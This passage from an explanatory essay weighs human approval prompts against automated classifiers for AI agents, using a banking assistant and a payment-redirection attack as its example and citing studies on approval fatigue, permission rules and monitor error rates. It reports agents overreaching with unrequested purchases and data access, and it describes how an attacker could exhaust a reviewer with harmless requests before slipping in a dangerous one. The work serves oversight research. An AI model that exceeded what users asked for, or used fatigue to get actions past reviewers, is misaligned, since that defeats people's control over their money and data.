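The detector is equally good in every row. The narrower checks leave out honest sessions in which this theft could not happen, but they also leave out attacks that steal a password or change a delivery address. Payments to new payees look more like fraud, so the detector might wrongly flag more of them. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would raise 250 false alarms, and one alarm in 27 would be real.

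With only 5,000 payments to new payees, the bank could skip the detector and ask the customer about each one. Someone who ran one session a day would be asked roughly once every 200 days. The questions would cover all ten attacks, including any like variant B, which most detectors would miss.

### What a false alarm costs

If each theft would take €900, the detector that checks every session prevents losses of about €8,550. If each alarm blocks the errand, the false alarms do more harm than the prevented thefts would have done if each costs the user more than 86 cents, and a late fee is usually higher than that. If the detector checks only new payees, it blocks about 50 honest payments, and the blocking does more harm than good only if each blocked payment costs the user more than €171.

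Asking users about a flagged action is less disruptive than blocking it. If each question takes half a minute, 10,000 questions would take about 83 hours in total, spread over thousands of people. But a question prevents a theft only if the person answers it correctly.

The alarm can also go back to the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the classifier blocks an action in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job. A false alarm then causes one retry. The user hears about the blocks only after three in a row or 20 in a session. This works in programming, where there is often a safer route to the same result, but Ana's assistant has no other way to pay a plumber whose account is new.

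Anthropic also measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of them. A slower second check of the flagged calls reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Even at the 0.4% rate, about 18% of sessions with 50 calls would include a false alarm, assuming errors are independent.

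### How often people catch a bad request

The largest experiment on people comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

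The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. But fatigue can't be the main reason they missed commands, because they missed about 83% even near the start. Neither the code nor the computer was theirs, so they had little at stake, and people guarding their own money might do better.

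In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requested commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve. This suggests that they look harder at occasional requests they can understand, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Older usage data in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* showed that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users did so more often. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests when they were tired or short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents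 YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval.

All of this evidence comes from programming, where an agent may ask hundreds of questions in a session. A bank that asked Ana about each new payee would interrupt her a few times a year, so she would have less reason to tire of the questions.

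Warnings that interrupt people help somewhat. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who saw only a notice at the start, 8.6% said yes or were unsure. The figure was 20% with a constant reminder and 25% with an alert that stopped their work when the agent's output looked suspicious. The paper gives conflicting sizes for these groups, which makes the differences less certain. People also find it easier to notice something odd than to refuse it.

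The alert worked best when people could easily check the problem. It raised the share of people who noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50% in a web-search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Variant B is likely to resemble the email task, because an alert can prompt Ana to look at the account number but can't show her whether it is right. Li and colleagues also found that people who missed the attack despite an alert often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the alert as a sign that the product was well protected.

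### Better requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions about approval requests that contain more information. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent has copied raw invoice data into the attached file. The recipient and file name look fine. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

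| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Unsafe approvals were clearly less common with more information. It is uncertain whether stating the combined effect reduced them further, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The statement also has to be correct, and the monitoring software behind it detected 89% of violations in a separate test.

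Half of the requests in this study were bad, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Ana would see far fewer bad requests and might become less careful. If people stayed as careful as the last group, they would stop seven or eight of the ten thefts in the invented example, but they would also refuse about 700 of the 5,000 honest payments to new payees.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of showing people a computer-use agent's steps. The new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident in their answers, but it did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

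### Rules set in advance

People could avoid repeated questions by deciding once what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day that included email, an airport trip and some purchases. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

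One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group set rules at the start, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
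|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setup |

The group with rules had the weakest protection. The difference between that group and the people who approved every action remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the model's group did not. People in all three groups let the assistant finish nearly all of the necessary work and felt well in control.

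The rules failed mainly because participants set most of them (114 of 140) to "ask" and then usually agreed when the assistant asked. Users had approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two cases of overreach without blocking any necessary action, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it.

Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. They may have felt the rules already protected them, or they may have chosen to be asked about cases they were inclined to accept. The study had no attacker and no real money, and the overreach was often mildly helpful. A €900 payment to a stranger would look odder than travel insurance. But an attacker who added a small, plausible extra to an order could expect many people to approve it, even if they had answered only a dozen questions.

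A rule for new payees would be more useful if it included a check Ana must complete before approving one, such as "Don't pay until I have confirmed the number by phone." That would at least give her a way to check an unfamiliar account number, which "Ask me" does not.

### Watching a browser, and heeding a bank

Some studies give more support to human supervision. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, and could skip any action they disagreed with. Hossain and colleagues, discussing that study, say that supervising an agent helped people avoid manipulative pages but narrowed their attention and took more mental effort. Unlike the participants, Ana would probably be doing something else while her assistant worked.

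Approvals needn't slow people down either. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared well-placed checks during a long task with a single check at the end. Its 48 participants finished 13.5% faster with the intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them. For Ana, the useful check comes before the payment.

Banks have warned customers about suspicious payments for years, and British banks began checking payees' names in 2020. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, still reported losses of more than £400 million in each year from 2021 to 2024 from frauds in which criminals tricked customers into sending money. Plenty of fraud therefore gets past the checks, but the total doesn't show how many people heeded a warning, because losses might have been higher without the checks. Name checks also produce innocent mismatches, for example when a plumber trades under a business name but has a bank account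 in their own name.

### Simulated reviewers

Simulations can explore what might happen after hundreds of requests, but their results depend on what the researcher assumes about people. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first C requests and then gets steadily worse. After ℓ requests, the chance of a correct decision about a dangerous action is:

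r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer is right every time up to the 25th request, half the time at the 50th and 20% of the time from the 65th on. Turan applied this model to 125 actions by coding agents. 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%.

An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by making the agent ask many harmless questions first. In the simulation, a dangerous action that came after 50 routine ones succeeded 40% of the time when the system asked about nearly everything, but never when it asked about only a quarter of the routine actions.

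Turan says that these results follow from the assumed fatigue and that a study of real people is still needed. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which looks much too generous given that Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The argument excludes bank fraud because a bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, so it can compare its software's decisions with people's and use whichever does better.

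### The argument for keeping people involved

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that all of them involved people in security. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could access, 15 asked for approval during a task, and 14 let users write rules. None used what the survey calls intent anchoring, in which a model checks each action against the user's request.

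According to the survey, some decisions depend on information that only the user has. If Ana asks her assistant to "pay the plumber", even a better model can't tell whether she has already paid in cash. A model that guards another model may also be vulnerable to the same attack. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that researchers have spent too much effort on automatic defences and neglected the people who have to approve actions and write rules.

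The survey's counts make the neglect look less clear-cut. It found 13 papers on rules written by users, more than in any other category, and only five on intent anchoring. Research on approvals does look thin, with five papers on a method that 15 of the 21 products use. That wide use is weak evidence that approvals work, since an "approve" button is easy to add. Chrome's User Alignment Critic seems close to intent anchoring, so the survey's count of zero products using intent anchoring may depend on which products it included.

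The products have changed since then too. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users can still set rules, but a model now makes most of the decisions.

Wang and colleagues respond to the objection that human approval can't scale by arguing that companies should make it less tiring. They point to browser warnings about insecure websites, which most people once ignored. After researchers simplified the wording, reduced the number of warnings and made the safe choice automatic, more people heeded them.

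### The argument that users get the blame

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh object to treating the user as the safety mechanism. They quote OpenAI's assurance to users of its 2025 agent that "you're always in control". In their view, a person can oversee an agent only if they understand its limits, can see what it is doing and direct it, and have time to step in. Companies often provide a button for stepping in without meeting the other conditions. The user then becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little chance to prevent.

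One case from their fieldwork in a biology laboratory resembles variant B. An agent had to average the movements of a group of fruit flies, but it used one fly to represent them all. By luck, the answer fell within the permitted range, and the researchers found the mistake only by going through the agent's steps. Someone who checks only the result can miss a bad step, just as Ana can see "€240 to the plumber" and miss where the account number came from. But reading everything is not realistic. In another study, five cooperating agents exchanged 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

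Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the work of oversight, with usable records, independent reviews of incidents and clear procedures for reporting failures. They expect human oversight to remain necessary. Wang and colleagues could fairly object that only Ana can say what she wants. Passi and Singh could reply that in variant B she clearly wants to pay the plumber but lacks reliable information about whose account it is.

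Both points can be right, because an approval often combines two questions. Ana knows best whether she wants to pay €240 for the repair, but her bank can more easily find out who owns the account and whether other customers have reported it. If the bank asks her to vouch for both, it gives her a responsibility she can't meet, and her approval may later count against her in a dispute over the loss.

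### Measurements from products in use

Companies that run these assistants could settle much of this with data they already have or could collect. The most basic figures are how many sessions, payments and new payees there were, and how many involved confirmed attacks. Without these, nobody can replace the invented rate of ten in a million with a real one. Companies should also report how many alarms were false and what happened next, including how many legitimate payments people abandoned.

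Approval rates can't show whether people are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether users catch them, and tracking whether users disagree with the agent less over time. A bank could do this with customers who agreed to take part. It would occasionally show a false account number in an approval request, make sure no money could move, and record whether the customer approved it. The results would be most useful if the bank analyzed first payments separately from later ones, and compared customers who had seen two requests that year with those who had seen two hundred.

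The bank would need to measure more than whether customers felt careful. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the problem). Yan's participants felt in control while approving most of the overreach they were asked about under their own rules, so only a measure of effective oversight could show that approvals protect customers' money.

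Companies could also randomly assign some users to approve every payment and others to approve only new payees, then compare thefts, unpaid bills and time spent. If attacks were as rare as in the invented example, a trial would need about five million sessions in each group to distinguish ten thefts per million from five. Testing users with planted requests would give an answer much sooner. If customers still caught most false account numbers after a year of occasional requests, approvals should be a main defence. If they caught only one in twenty, like Anthropic's testers late in a session, banks would do better to delay the first payment to any account until they had checked the account themselves.
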